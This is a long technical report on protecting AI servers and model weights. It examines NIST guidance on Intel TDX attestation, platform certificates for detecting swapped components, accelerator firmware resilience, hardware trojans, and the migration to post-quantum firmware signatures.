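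This shows that the parts work together and that an encrypted model can produce a result inside a TDX virtual machine. But the checks in the printed run were weaker than the draft describes. According to the text, the broker's policy requires TDX and an up-to-date trusted computing base, meaning the hardware, firmware and software on which the TEE's security depends. In the printed policy, the setting that enforces the up-to-date requirement is "false", so a machine with outdated TEE firmware and a known flaw could meet the broker's conditions.

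The printed policy also contains no measurement of the workload. It checks that the request comes from a TDX virtual machine, but not which operating system or program is running there. An attacker who rented a genuine TDX machine, installed a program to copy the model and obtained a valid token could satisfy this policy. The key manager's policy might stop the release, but the draft does not include that policy or an example of a request being refused under it.

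Operators who copy the example can fix both problems by turning on the firmware check and adding the workload's expected measurements, and they should do so before using it to protect anything valuable. Elsewhere, Bartock and colleagues explain that a policy may require current TEE firmware and an approved version of the model.

The sample setup also puts parties together that should be separate. The printed run uses the address that the draft gives for a broker on the same virtual machine as the workload, and the sample settings place the key manager on the broker's machine. The workload also skips the usual check of the broker's certificate. The draft says some of these shortcuts keep the demonstration simple. A real customer would run the broker and key manager where the workload's operator could not control them, since anyone who controls both can release the key without attestation.

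The draft calls the process both "passport" and "background check" attestation, which may also confuse readers because the IETF uses these names for different models. In the passport model, a device collects the verifier's result and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and sends it to the verifier. The draft's steps follow the passport model, so the workload has to reach Intel's service before it can ask for the key.

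The draft suggests that operators can automate these checks "without significantly impacting performance or scalability", but it reports no measurements of either, such as the time needed to release a key, the slowdown from encrypted memory or the number of requests the broker can handle. It also reports no attempts to break the system. The file name suggests that the model is a linear regression, which needs only about nine parameters for eight inputs, so its speed would reveal little about how a large language model would perform.

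### The role of Intel

In this prototype, Intel makes the processor, vouches for the key that signs the quote, runs the service that checks the quote, and supplies the broker. Customers need a subscription to Intel Trust Authority.

Any customer using TDX must already trust Intel's hardware, because a flaw or backdoor there could defeat the protection no matter who checks the quote. Using Intel's online service adds further risks. A workload that needs a new token cannot get its key while the service is down. If an attacker takes over the service, or a government compels Intel to cooperate, the service could also issue a token for a machine that should have failed the check.

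The earlier prototypes also used Intel's attestation software, but ran it on servers in NIST's lab. IR 8320E says the verifier may be the customer or an outside service. A customer could therefore run its own verifier and use it to check Intel's signatures. It would still depend on Intel to identify genuine processors, but no longer on Intel's online service for each decision.

### No accelerator in the chain

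Every part of the architecture in IR 8320E concerns a processor TEE, although the draft describes its subject as AI workloads. In the last technical appendix, which shows the attestation and the run itself, the evidence comes only from Intel TDX, and the broker's policy has conditions only for TDX. No GPU or other accelerator appears anywhere in the draft, including its list of abbreviations.

The diabetes model does not need an accelerator, because a processor can evaluate it almost instantly. For a large model, the software would decrypt the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) in the virtual machine's protected memory and then copy them to several accelerators, which would do most of the computation. TDX does not by itself protect the weights once they are in an accelerator's memory.

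Suppose a company uses the draft's design to protect such a model on a server with eight GPUs, and an attacker has altered the firmware on one of them. The virtual machine's quote is correct, Intel issues the token, and the release satisfies both policies. Every check in the design works, but none examines the altered GPU, which then receives its share of the weights and leaks them.

To cover this case, the broker would have to require evidence from each accelerator before releasing the key and confirm that those accelerators are the ones connected to the attested virtual machine. It would also need reference values for their firmware. The draft's policies could in principle include these conditions, but NIST has not yet shown a prototype that does this.

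## How can a buyer tell whether a machine was altered before delivery?

A buyer can compare the delivered machine with a signed list of the parts it contained when it left the factory. NIST demonstrated this check in 2022 on laptops and servers from several manufacturers. The check can reveal a swapped part if the list identifies that part precisely enough. It would miss a chip that was altered while being designed or fabricated, because the list would already include the altered chip. Buyers depend mostly on what they know about their suppliers to address these earlier risks, and NIST covers that in separate guidance.

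### Researching suppliers and writing contracts

NIST's general guidance on supply-chain risk is SP 800-161r1, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022). It covers products that may be counterfeit, contain malicious functions or have weaknesses because of poor manufacturing. It advises organizations on how to manage their purchasing, not on how to test a machine. It assigns tasks to senior management, business units and the teams that run individual systems, and provides templates for policies, plans and risk assessments.

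Its controls on supplier assessment, provenance and contract terms matter most to someone buying servers. SR-6, the assessment control, calls for a review of each supplier's risks at an interval the buyer chooses. According to *SR-6 Supplier Assessments and Reviews*, a copy of the control's text, the review covers foreign ownership or influence and the supplier's ability to assess its own suppliers. The buyer can do the review itself or hire an independent party to do it.

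SR-4 covers provenance, the history of a component's origin, owners, locations and changes. An extension, SR-4(4), calls for evidence to support that history. According to Mitratech's *Using NIST SP 800-161 for Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management*, this includes validating what is inside the system and its components.

Mitratech's *NIST and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management* lists the contracting steps: set security requirements for suppliers, put them in a formal agreement, tell suppliers how the buyer will check compliance, and then check it. A buyer of AI servers could use such an agreement to require a signed parts list for each server, including every accelerator, and notice of any substitution before shipping.

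In July 2026, NIST added a short guide to the research to do before any contract. NIST (2026) describes it as "the minimum amount of reasonable research" on a potential supplier. *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Management* (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, 2026) divides the research into five headings. The questions in the table come from NIST's (2024) draft for comment, which called the third heading "stability".

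| Heading | What the buyer tries to find out |
|---|---|
| Foreign ownership, control or influence | Whether a foreign government has a significant stake, or can legally make the supplier share designs or source code |
| Provenance | Where the supplier develops, makes, assembles, tests and stores its products |
| Resilience | Whether the supplier is in financial or legal trouble, and whether counterfeits of its products are in circulation |
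| Foundational cyber practices | Whether attackers have breached the supplier, and how quickly it fixes known flaws |
| Supply chain tiers | Which companies supply the supplier, and whether several suppliers depend on the same one |

Buyers can do a basic version with public sources such as company filings and government exclusion lists. The draft warns that the official country of origin may be only the country of assembly, while important parts came from elsewhere. It also notes that tracing the supply chain further is much harder and more expensive.

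A buyer can research a supplier well and still not know whether somebody opened a particular server in a warehouse. NIST illustrates the problem with an invented company that buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before. The new servers are 25% slower than the old ones and send traffic to unfamiliar foreign addresses. Investigators find counterfeit parts and malware in the servers, and more counterfeit parts in the reseller's warehouse.

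NIST also compares the company's options, using made-up numbers. Demanding more information on provenance raises costs by 20% and cuts the impact by 20%, while switching to another supplier raises costs by 40% and cuts the impact by 80%. If switching is in fact more effective, buyers of AI accelerators have more reason to check each machine themselves, because they have few suppliers to choose from.

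### From the factory record to the buyer's check

SP 1800-34, NIST's guide to checking delivered machines, relies on the platform certificate, a signed list of a machine's parts and other attributes, such as model names, serial numbers and firmware information. Manufacturers, resellers and even the buyer's own IT department can create one. A typical check has seven steps:

1. At the factory, a software tool collects the details of the machine's parts and reads the certificate of its TPM's endorsement key.
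2. The manufacturer puts the parts and the TPM's identity in a platform certificate and signs it.
3. After delivery, the buyer obtains the certificate from the machine or from the manufacturer's website.
4. The buyer checks the signature, using a root certificate from the manufacturer.
5. The buyer confirms that the TPM in the machine is the one named in the certificate.
6. A tool scans the machine and compares its parts with the list.
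7. If everything matches, the buyer adds the machine to its inventory and repeats the check while the machine is in use.

Step 5 stops an attacker from shipping an altered machine with a certificate copied from an untouched one. The copied certificate would have a valid signature, but it would name a different TPM. A platform certificate in this format contains no key of its own, so the proof of identity has to come from the TPM. In one of NIST's examples, HP issued the certificate, and its holder entry identified a TPM made by Infineon.

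Dell's servers use a slightly different method. The BMC creates a key at the factory and stores the signed certificate. Dell's tool later challenges the BMC to prove that it still has the private key. The tool compares the parts only after this step, and it also checks the serial number of the TPM's certificate. The tool works without a network connection, which suits a data center that keeps new servers isolated.

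NIST recommends isolating a new machine until it passes its checks. For most of the machines in the lab, the administrator also started a separate operating system over the network and ran the parts scan from there, so malware in the installed operating system could not interfere. The machine's own firmware still ran, and firmware altered by an attacker might have given the scanner the expected serial numbers. The parts check is therefore much stronger alongside a firmware check, which NIST added using a scanner from Eclypsium. NIST mentions signed reference values for firmware as a possible later addition.

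### What NIST tested

The project began with laptops and later added servers. None of the devices NIST lists is an AI accelerator.

| Machines | Where the buyer got the record | Tool for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Dell and HP laptops | The laptop's startup partition | HIRS, from the NSA |
| Lenovo and HP laptops supplied by Intel | Intel's website | Intel's Transparent Supply Chain tools |
| Server with an Intel board | Intel's website | Intel's Transparent Supply Chain tools |
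| Dell PowerEdge R650 server | The server's BMC | Dell's Secured Component Verification |
| HPE ProLiant DL360 server | Secure storage in the server | HPE's Platform Certificate Verification Tool |

NIST ran three scenarios: creating the record, checking a machine on arrival, and checking it again in use. At first, the lab had to make its own certificates for the Dell and HP laptops. In the second phase, both companies supplied laptops with certificates they had created and signed at the factory, which is closer to what a buyer would need.

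The acceptance checks worked on machines from all the manufacturers, but the team tested less widely whether they would detect a mismatch. On machines using Intel's tools, the team replaced the correct parts file with one from another machine, then tried an incorrect platform certificate. Both checks failed, as they should, and Microsoft's device-management software detected the failures. To imitate a component swap under HIRS, the team changed a virtual machine's virtual hardware, and the system detected that too. NIST does not report testing whether the checks would detect a part physically replaced in a real machine.

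HP's laptops could also detect some kinds of tampering directly. The team simulated repeated attempts to get into the firmware settings, both at the keyboard and through software. In another test, removing the cover disabled the laptop until an administrator unlocked it. A cover sensor like this could reveal that someone had opened a machine, even if they changed none of the parts on the parts list.

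As with the cloud prototype in SP 1800-19, nobody mounted a realistic attack on the system, and NIST assumes that the lab's own infrastructure was secure. The project doesn't cover changes to the operating system or anything a customer can't verify electronically. Some of the software was also experimental. The NSA describes HIRS as a proof of concept for testing, not production use, and NIST tells adopters to expect "gaps and challenges".

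Repairs complicate the later checks because a replacement part doesn't match the factory record. One solution is a delta certificate, usually issued by the machine's owner, which lists authorized changes since the original certificate. With Intel's system, the owner uploads the new configuration and Intel's platform regenerates the record. For Dell's servers, a technician creates a new list and Dell signs it.

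A company checking its own machines can use any of these methods. An outside inspector should be more careful with delta certificates, since a dishonest owner could issue one to approve a swap it wanted to hide.

### Hard drives with their own keys

The most useful part of SP 1800-34 for accelerators may be its test of three Seagate hard drives connected to the server that had the Intel board. Each drive had its own certificates and private keys, so it could prove its identity without relying on the server's TPM.

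Intel's tool first checked the drive's certificate against Seagate's root certificate. It then sent the drive a challenge based on the time, and the drive signed a response with its private key.

To find out which firmware the drive was running, the tool next sent it a random 16-byte nonce. The drive returned a signed message containing hashes of its firmware. The team compared these with reference values it had received for the project, though NIST would prefer manufacturers to publish them in advance. Only the hash comparison could detect malicious firmware on a genuine drive, because the drive would still pass the identity check.

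### One accelerator swapped out of eight

Suppose a company orders a server with eight accelerators of the same model. At the factory, the manufacturer lists their serial numbers, A-1001 to A-1008, in the platform certificate. While the server is in a warehouse, an attacker replaces A-1005 with an altered accelerator, B-7310.

When the server arrives, the manufacturer's signature is valid because nobody has changed the certificate. The TPM check also passes because the attacker did not touch the motherboard. Only the comparison of parts reveals the swap. Seven accelerators match, but the tool finds B-7310 in place of A-1005.

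The company would miss the swap if the certificate listed only "eight accelerators" and their model. It could also miss it if the attacker had programmed the replacement to report the old serial number. The result depends on what the certificate contains and on what the attacker installed:

| Details in the certificate | Replacement is another model | Same model, different serial number | Same model, copied serial number |
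|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Model and serial number | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Model, serial number and public key, with a challenge | Detected | Detected | Detected |

In the last row, the buyer's tool sends each accelerator a nonce to sign, much as Intel's tool challenged the hard drives. The replacement can have the same serial number and public key as the original, but it can't produce a valid signature without A-1005's private key. This assumes the attacker has not extracted that key and cannot forward the nonce to the original accelerator for signing.

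An accelerator without its own key can identify itself only with information that another device could copy, such as a serial number. The server's TPM can't check whether that number is true. The buyer would have to rely on tamper-evident packaging, records of who handled the shipment, and a physical inspection, which might not help much if the attacker had also copied the label.

Checking a key would not rule out every alteration either. The attacker could leave A-1005 in place and alter its firmware or add something to the circuit board around it, and the chip would still sign the nonce correctly. Measurements could reveal the altered firmware, but finding a change to the board might require a physical inspection.

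The tools also have to check the accelerators. NIST's description of Intel's scan lists the processor, motherboard, chassis, memory, batteries, power supplies, drives, and keyboard, pointing and network devices, but no GPU or other accelerator. A tool limited to that list could approve the server without examining its eight accelerators, the parts that matter most to an AI company. A buyer should therefore name the accelerators in the contract, require a serial number and public key for each, and confirm that the checking tool reads them.

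In 2022, NIST expected component checks to improve. SP 1800-34 makes two suggestions for future work. The first is to use SPDM, the standard for requesting measurements from a device, to communicate securely with individual parts. The second is to extend the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a method for giving small devices an identity, to parts that cannot have a full hardware root of trust.

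### Changes made before the record exists

A platform certificate records only what the manufacturer believed it was shipping. If an attacker had altered the accelerator's design files two years earlier, all eight accelerators would contain the same malicious circuit. They would still have genuine serial numbers and keys, match the certificate and pass every check in the table. The certificate also covers only one machine, so it could not be used to count accelerators that an owner had never declared.

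*Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting that NIST held in February 2024. There, Matthew Areno of Intel divided a chip's path to the customer into seven stages: concept, development, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning and deployment. The industry had no standard model, so Areno used his own. An attacker might interfere at any of the early stages, before there is a finished machine to record.

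Another speaker, Ankur Srivastava of the University of Maryland, described research on hardware trojans, malicious circuits hidden in a chip. An attacker can design one to stay inactive until the chip receives a secret input, so ordinary tests can easily miss the trojan.

Testing can miss a trojan that activates only when a chip receives one particular number. If the number is 32 bits long, a tester trying a billion per second could go through all 2^32 possibilities in about four seconds. With a 64-bit number, the same test would take about 585 years. An attacker can make the search harder still by requiring several inputs in the right order.

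Testers can also look for side effects of the extra circuit, which takes up space and uses some power. Rekhi and colleagues consider such analysis essential because functional testing alone is limited. A larger or more complex trigger leaves more to find, so the attacker faces a trade-off. The Maryland group is studying this trade-off by building and testing many kinds of trojans. On an AI accelerator with tens of billions of transistors, a circuit of a few thousand would be a very small addition. The tester would also need a reliable chip or design for comparison, and an attacker who had changed the original design might have corrupted that reference too.

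Little public data exists on how often any of this happens. Peter Mell of NIST told the workshop that researchers had found confirmed hardware bugs in fewer than half of the known categories of hardware weakness. Public records list thousands of software bugs a year but very few hardware bugs. Hardware may have fewer flaws, or people may look for them less and disclose fewer, so a buyer can't treat the small number of reports as evidence that chips are free of flaws.

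### Tracing chips back to their makers

The 2024 workshop report, IR 8532, mainly sets out a work plan for NIST. It proposes a cybersecurity profile for chip factories, a framework for securing chips throughout their life, and research on how to measure hardware security, but it contains no new test for buyers.

At another NIST hardware workshop, on January 26, 2026, participants wanted common terms and compatible ways of establishing trust (Rekhi, Goren and Guo, *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, IR 8615, 2026). They also called for guidance on AI hardware and for cryptographic identities and attestation throughout a chip's life, according to NIST's announcement of the report, *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026).

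These are sensible priorities, and the mention of AI hardware is welcome because so much guidance was written for ordinary computers. But IR 8615 contains recommendations from a meeting, not requirements that a supplier could be tested against. Its most important suggestion may be procurement requirements, which large buyers could use to make suppliers provide the evidence.

The next day, NIST held a separate workshop on tracing chips, with speakers from companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi report in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* that participants were willing to agree on standards but reluctant to reveal proprietary data or replace their internal systems, and that they did not agree on who should pay. Chips that combine smaller pieces, called chiplets, from several vendors are harder to trace because a buyer has to trace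 every contributor.

The group of large cloud companies and chipmakers aimed to agree on a minimum set of data within six months and to try it out within a year. NIST planned to start work on a prototype soon afterward and said it would probably hold a workshop in spring 2027 on its progress. If the prototype covers accelerators, it could give buyers evidence from much earlier than the platform certificate does.

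NIST's most concrete result so far is IR 8536, *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, September 2026). It describes how companies can record events such as making, shipping or assembling a part, and link each record cryptographically to earlier ones. For an accelerator, the chain of records might run from the foundry to the chip packager, then to the card maker, the server maker and the reseller. Each company keeps its own records rather than adding them to a central database, and shares only what is necessary, so trade secrets can stay private.

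If somebody at the card maker changes an old record to hide where a batch of chips came from, the altered record no longer matches the link to the original in the server maker's record. A buyer who follows the chain can see that something is wrong. This works only for changes made after the link was created. If the foundry's first record is false, the links preserve the false information. A record can also become attached to the wrong chip if they are connected only by a serial number that somebody can copy.

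IR 8536 is a general framework for manufacturing, so the chip industry would have to adapt it. It comes with example Python code, which was still under final review at the time of release, according to NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*. A server buyer could ask suppliers to keep records in this form, but would learn little about an accelerator's origins unless the foundry and the packaging company took part.

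## Does the firmware in AI accelerators meet the same standard?

Buyers cannot assume that it does. SP 800-193 is broad enough to cover AI accelerators, and at least some accelerators check the signature on their own firmware, but no official program appears to test accelerators against all of its requirements. Those requirements date from 2018, and even an accelerator that meets them may use a signature algorithm that NIST now plans to retire and that nobody can replace after the chip is made.

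### How the GPU's role has changed

The 2017 draft of SP 800-193 lists the GPU among 14 kinds of platform device, but treats it mainly as the part that drives a client computer's screen. The only danger the draft mentions for the GPU is that attackers could use it as a base for attacking the rest of the system.

An accelerator in an AI server is a more valuable target. Guo and Tomlinson explain that high-bandwidth memory, packaged with the accelerator, holds a model's weights and working data during training and use. Malicious firmware on the accelerator might therefore steal or change a model without attacking anything else in the server. Data centers may also divide one accelerator among several customers, so one malicious firmware image could expose all of them.

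The fact that a server can boot without its accelerators does not necessarily put them outside NIST SP 800-193. The draft includes network cards even though a machine can start without one, and it includes the BMC on similar grounds. A server vendor might still argue that accelerators are excluded, because the abstract of Regenscheid's final version defines the platform as the components needed "to boot and operate a system".

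The argument for including accelerators is therefore strong, and a buyer can act on it without waiting for the server vendor to agree. The draft sets its requirements for individual devices because different companies make them, so a contract can apply those requirements directly to an accelerator card. Without such a clause, a vendor could call a server resilient after leaving its eight accelerators off the list of critical devices.

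### Keeping bad code off an accelerator board

Nvidia's HGX H100 board, which server makers build into their machines, has eight GPUs and four switch chips that connect them. Nvidia's firmware guides list a firmware image for each of these chips and another for the small root-of-trust chip that protects it. That makes 24 images, not counting those for the board's own controllers, the host processor, the BMC or the network cards.

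The host's driver loads some of an accelerator's code when it starts the card, so that code is never in the card's flash memory. The compute section of an AMD GPU contains several small processors whose programs the driver supplies. A security processor on the GPU validates these programs before they run. Nvidia's driver also loads the program for a management processor on its recent GPUs.

Loading firmware from the host makes it harder for malware to persist on the card, because a reset removes the running code. But the flash lock that SP 800-193 requires doesn't protect this firmware, which is stored on the host's disk with the operating system. Security then depends on the signature check and on whether the accelerator rejects old but validly signed firmware from a compromised host.

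### Settings that an accelerator cannot simply reset

Accelerators also have critical data, which can include the setting that turns on error correction, the mode that isolates a customer's work, and power limits. Recent Nvidia data-center GPUs keep a permanent record of faulty memory rows that they have replaced with spares, much like the list of damaged sectors that the draft gives as an example for hard drives.

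That record fits badly with the requirement that devices be able to restore factory defaults. A new accelerator's list is empty or very short, so restoring that list after three years would put the faulty rows back into use. The draft addresses this kind of problem for data that only the firmware manages, such as a drive's record of wear. Losing such data can permanently disable a device, so Regenscheid wants it to have the highest level of protection, meaning that the rest of the platform cannot write to it.

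A vendor therefore needs to say which settings its recovery process resets and which it keeps. The safer design for the memory record stores a protected second copy and scans the memory if both copies fail.

### Telling an attack from a broken chip

Detection under SP 800-193 checks firmware and settings, not the results of calculations. An accelerator with genuine firmware can still calculate incorrectly. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces a wrong answer without reporting an error. They write that many defective chips escape today's manufacturing tests.

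An attacker could disguise tampering as one of these faults. Malicious firmware that occasionally changed a result would look much like a defective chip, and the operator might replace the card without examining its code. Checking the firmware's signature before startup would distinguish tampering from a defect, at least for an image in flash. Remedies for silent corruption would also help. Google combines software checks, hardware screening and redundancy, and repeating a calculation on another accelerator can expose a wrong result whatever its cause.

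According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed server can stop a training run that has lasted for weeks. Because breakdowns are so common, the log should record when a card has failed its signature check, so that staff can tell this from an ordinary breakdown.

### Restarting the job and repairing the card

The AI data center draft has a section on fault tolerance, but the recovery it describes restores the computation without repairing the damaged accelerator. If a server fails partway through a step, the remaining servers can continue the run by repeating only the lost work, instead of going back to the last saved copy of the model.

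SP 800-193 covers the accelerator card itself. Suppose an attacker erases the firmware on all 8,000 accelerators in 1,000 servers. If a technician needs half an hour to reprogram each card, the repair takes 4,000 hours of work, and no spare servers would be left to take over the training run. If each card had a protected backup image, or could receive one over the management network, most of the cards could be working again the same day.

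An operator that restores the accelerators while the attacker still controls the BMC may have to restore them again. An accelerator should not rejoin a training run until its firmware has passed a new check, because its links give it access to data from the other accelerators.

### What the vendors describe

Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators to companies that operate them. Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) mostly rent out accelerators of their own design, so their customers usually cannot inspect the hardware or choose its firmware. The table lists the mechanisms the four companies have described publicly and what a buyer would still need to establish. A question in the last column does not mean the feature is missing.

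| Vendor | Mechanism it describes | What a buyer still needs to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | The H100 GPU has a root of trust in the chip and runs only firmware signed by Nvidia; separate root-of-trust chips guard parts of the HGX board | Which requirements of SP 800-193 each chip meets, and what happens if every stored copy of its firmware is bad |
| AMD | A security processor on the GPU validates code before loading it into the other processors | How the card restores firmware in its own flash, and whether it refuses old signed code |
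| Google | Titan, a Google security chip, checks boot firmware on servers and peripherals | How far those checks reach into the firmware of each TPU |
| AWS | Nitro, a set of AWS cards and chips, controls server firmware and blocks unauthorized changes to it | How a Trainium accelerator's own firmware is checked and restored |

Descriptions of firmware protection are more useful when they name the chip and firmware version. A server described as having a hardware root of trust may have one only on its motherboard. A description of the H100 may not apply to its successors, because a new generation can move the root of trust or change which component stores the firmware.

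Customers using Google's or AWS's accelerators must rely mainly on what the provider chooses to publish or include in a signed report. Someone who buys a card can test some of its behavior by trying to load an altered image or an old signed image, and by interrupting an update. If the card fails one of these tests, that firmware version does not meet the standard, but passing them does not show that the mechanism resists a skilled attacker.

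### What a compromised BMC can do to the accelerators behind it

Two cases from 2025 show why accelerators need their own checks. A flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware that several server makers use, could let an attacker control a server's BMC without a valid login. SecurityWeek reported that flaws in Supermicro's BMC firmware could let an attacker install a malicious image despite the firmware's signature checks.

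Cyber Security News reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the AMI flaw, CVE-2024-54085, to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

Neither flaw was in an accelerator, but the BMC often delivers firmware to accelerators and controls their power. A compromised BMC could withhold a security update, switch accelerators off or report false version numbers to an administrator. If the accelerators accept old versions, it could also install an old, genuine image with a known flaw. It should not be able to install a forged image on an accelerator that verifies signatures itself.

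An accelerator that relies on the BMC for those checks has no such defense, and one compromised BMC could put a forged image on every such accelerator in the server. SP 800-193 permits this arrangement if the BMC meets the requirements on the accelerator's behalf, but both cases weaken the argument for relying on the BMC. For a device that holds valuable model weights, a separate check in or next to the accelerator seems well worth adding.

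### A root of trust that chipmakers can share

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust inside a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project. It consists of a small processor, read-only startup code, circuits for cryptography and storage for keys. A chipmaker can build it into a GPU, a CPU or a network chip instead of designing its own root of trust.

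Caliptra starts before most of the surrounding chip. It verifies its own firmware, then provides an identity for the chip and a protected record of measurements. In version 1, the surrounding chip is still responsible for much of the updating and repair of firmware. Version 2 adds an optional larger subsystem that can also manage how the chip's firmware loads and recovers. A chip that contains Caliptra therefore does not necessarily meet SP 800-193, especially if it uses version 1.

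Because the design is open, outside researchers can look for flaws in the code and the circuits. But they cannot tell from the published files whether a factory built the circuits as designed, or whether the chipmaker connected the block properly to the rest of the chip.

Many existing data centers use accelerators that came out before version 1.0 of Caliptra was released in 2024, such as Nvidia's H100 (introduced in 2022) and AMD's MI300X (launched in 2023), so those chips cannot contain the finished design. A newer accelerator does not necessarily use Caliptra just because its vendor helped found the project. Buyers should ask which version of Caliptra, if any, is in the chip they are ordering, and which of its functions the chipmaker has turned on.

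### Open designs for the board

OpenPRoT is a project to write open firmware for a separate root-of-trust chip, which sits on the server board and can check several other devices. Its *Firmware Resiliency* chapter takes its three functions from SP 800-193. The sections on the resilience of the root-of-trust chip and on the devices connected to it both contain only "TBD". The second section would cover accelerators. For now, a vendor that cites OpenPRoT is indicating the direction of its design without committing to any recovery behavior.

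The Open Compute Project's specification for secure firmware recovery is more concrete. It defines how a working component, usually the BMC, can repair a device that has no usable firmware:

1. The device reports that it cannot start and gives a reason.
2. The BMC sends a recovery image over a simple management connection.
3. The device verifies the image's signature.
4. The device runs the image, which can then restore the full firmware.

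A common recovery procedure is valuable in a server with parts from many companies, because the baseboard management controller (BMC) can repair them all the same way. The signature check works even if the BMC is compromised, though a compromised BMC can block delivery of the firmware image. The device still needs a small amount of code that survives an attack and can receive and verify the image. An accelerator with no flash of its own can get its firmware the same way at every start.

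The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. program provides outside review of firmware. Its short public reports identify the reviewed firmware by its hash, which a buyer can use to check whether a delivered accelerator has the same version. Vendors decide whether to publish the reports, so a missing report does not mean that no review took place. A buyer can require publication, and a new review after major changes, as a condition of purchase.

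### Keys and algorithms fixed in silicon

The first signature check in an accelerator usually depends on a key hash in one-time fuses and on code in read-only memory. Software can't change the hash if the key leaks, or the code if the signature algorithm is broken.

If a private key leaks, a well-designed chip can switch to another. Caliptra, for example, supports several manufacturer keys, and a chipmaker can permanently revoke one by blowing a fuse. The revocation works only on chips that receive it, so the manufacturer has to revoke the leaked key on every accelerator before an attacker can use it there.

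Spare keys do not help if the signature algorithm is broken. A sufficiently powerful attack on RSA or elliptic-curve signatures lets an attacker calculate the private key from the public key, which normally comes with each firmware image. The attacker could do the same for every spare key that uses the same algorithm. The accelerator would then accept malicious firmware as genuine and start normally.

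SP 800-193 does little to prevent this. Its final version calls for signatures under FIPS 186-4, according to *NIST SP 800-147,BIOS 保护指南*, a Chinese-language summary. FIPS 186-4, which NIST has since replaced, covered RSA and elliptic-curve methods but not post-quantum signatures, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. An accelerator could therefore meet every requirement in the 2018 text even if its root of trust cannot verify a post-quantum signature.

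The danger comes later for signatures than for encryption. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they can decrypt once a method becomes available. A future forgery cannot change which firmware an accelerator ran in 2026. But if a chip with its signature algorithm in read-only memory is in service from 2026 to 2032, the algorithm has to stay secure for all six years.

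### Signatures built from hashes

In 2020, NIST SP 800-208 approved two related families of signatures suited to firmware, LMS and XMSS, whose security depends on hash functions. It recommends them mainly for products that need a signature scheme soon, will last a long time and would be difficult to change later. The read-only memory of an accelerator fits that description well.

The basic element is a chain of hashes. The signer picks a secret random value x, hashes it 15 times and publishes the result:

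**y = H¹⁵(x)**

To sign a digit d from 0 to 15, the signer reveals the value partway along the chain:

**s = Hᵈ(x)**

The verifier hashes s another 15 − d times and checks that the result is y. For the digit 9, that takes six more hashes. An attacker who wanted to sign 8 would have to go back one step from the revealed value, which means reversing the hash function.

However, anyone can move forward and calculate the value for 10 from the signature on 9. The scheme therefore also signs a checksum that falls whenever a digit rises, so an attacker who moves forward in one chain has to move backward in another. A SHA-256 hash of a firmware image has 64 digits of this size, and the checksum adds three, so the signature needs 67 values of 32 bytes each, or 2,144 bytes.

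Each set of chains can safely sign only one image. A second signature would reveal different points on the same chains, and an attacker could combine the two to forge a third. LMS and XMSS solve this by placing many one-time keys under a tree of hashes. A tree with ten levels allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 signatures, and the device needs only the hash at the top. Each signature includes ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes, that connect its one-time key to the top.

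An LMS signature of this kind, including some identifying data, takes about 2.5 kilobytes, compared with 96 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature on the P-384 curve. That is still small next to a firmware image of several megabytes. Verification needs roughly 500 hashes and only simple code, which suits a root of trust.

The difficulty falls on the manufacturer, which must never use the same one-time key twice. Restoring the signing system from an old backup could cause it to reuse a key, so SP 800-208 requires hardware that does not export the private keys. The manufacturer therefore has to prepare keys in more than one signing device in advance, or a single hardware failure could leave it unable to sign updates.

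NIST approved two more post-quantum signature methods in 2024 that avoid this problem. ML-DSA is based on lattices, and its strongest version has 4,627-byte signatures. SLH-DSA uses hashes and has even larger signatures. Caliptra's first version can check an LMS signature alongside an elliptic-curve one, and the second can use ML-DSA in place of LMS. If both signatures are required, an attacker has to break two unrelated methods.

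A chipmaker still has to choose a signature scheme carefully, because post-quantum schemes are not guaranteed to be secure. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems, but a chipmaker that had already put HAWK into read-only memory as its only signature scheme could not have removed it.

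### A shorter timetable

In October 2026, NIST published IR 8547, its plan for retiring the older algorithms. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, as the report is titled (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), identifies the vulnerable standards and their replacements, and treats code signing as a separate migration problem. Regenscheid, who wrote SP 800-193, is a co-author. The report supports an executive order directing federal agencies to start with their most sensitive systems. It sets deadlines and preparation steps, according to *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026).

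The November 2024 draft had proposed to disallow quantum-vulnerable signatures after 2035. An accelerator installed in 2026 could reach the end of its useful life before then. But the proposed timetable was based on the threat from quantum computers, and a better attack using ordinary computers can also break a signature algorithm.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to migrate in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

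The statement names no algorithms, so the owner of an accelerator cannot tell from it whether the chip's signature check is affected. It is prudent to plan for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures to be usable for less time than NIST assumed in its draft. A company can move much of its software to new signature algorithms within months, but not the startup code in its accelerators.

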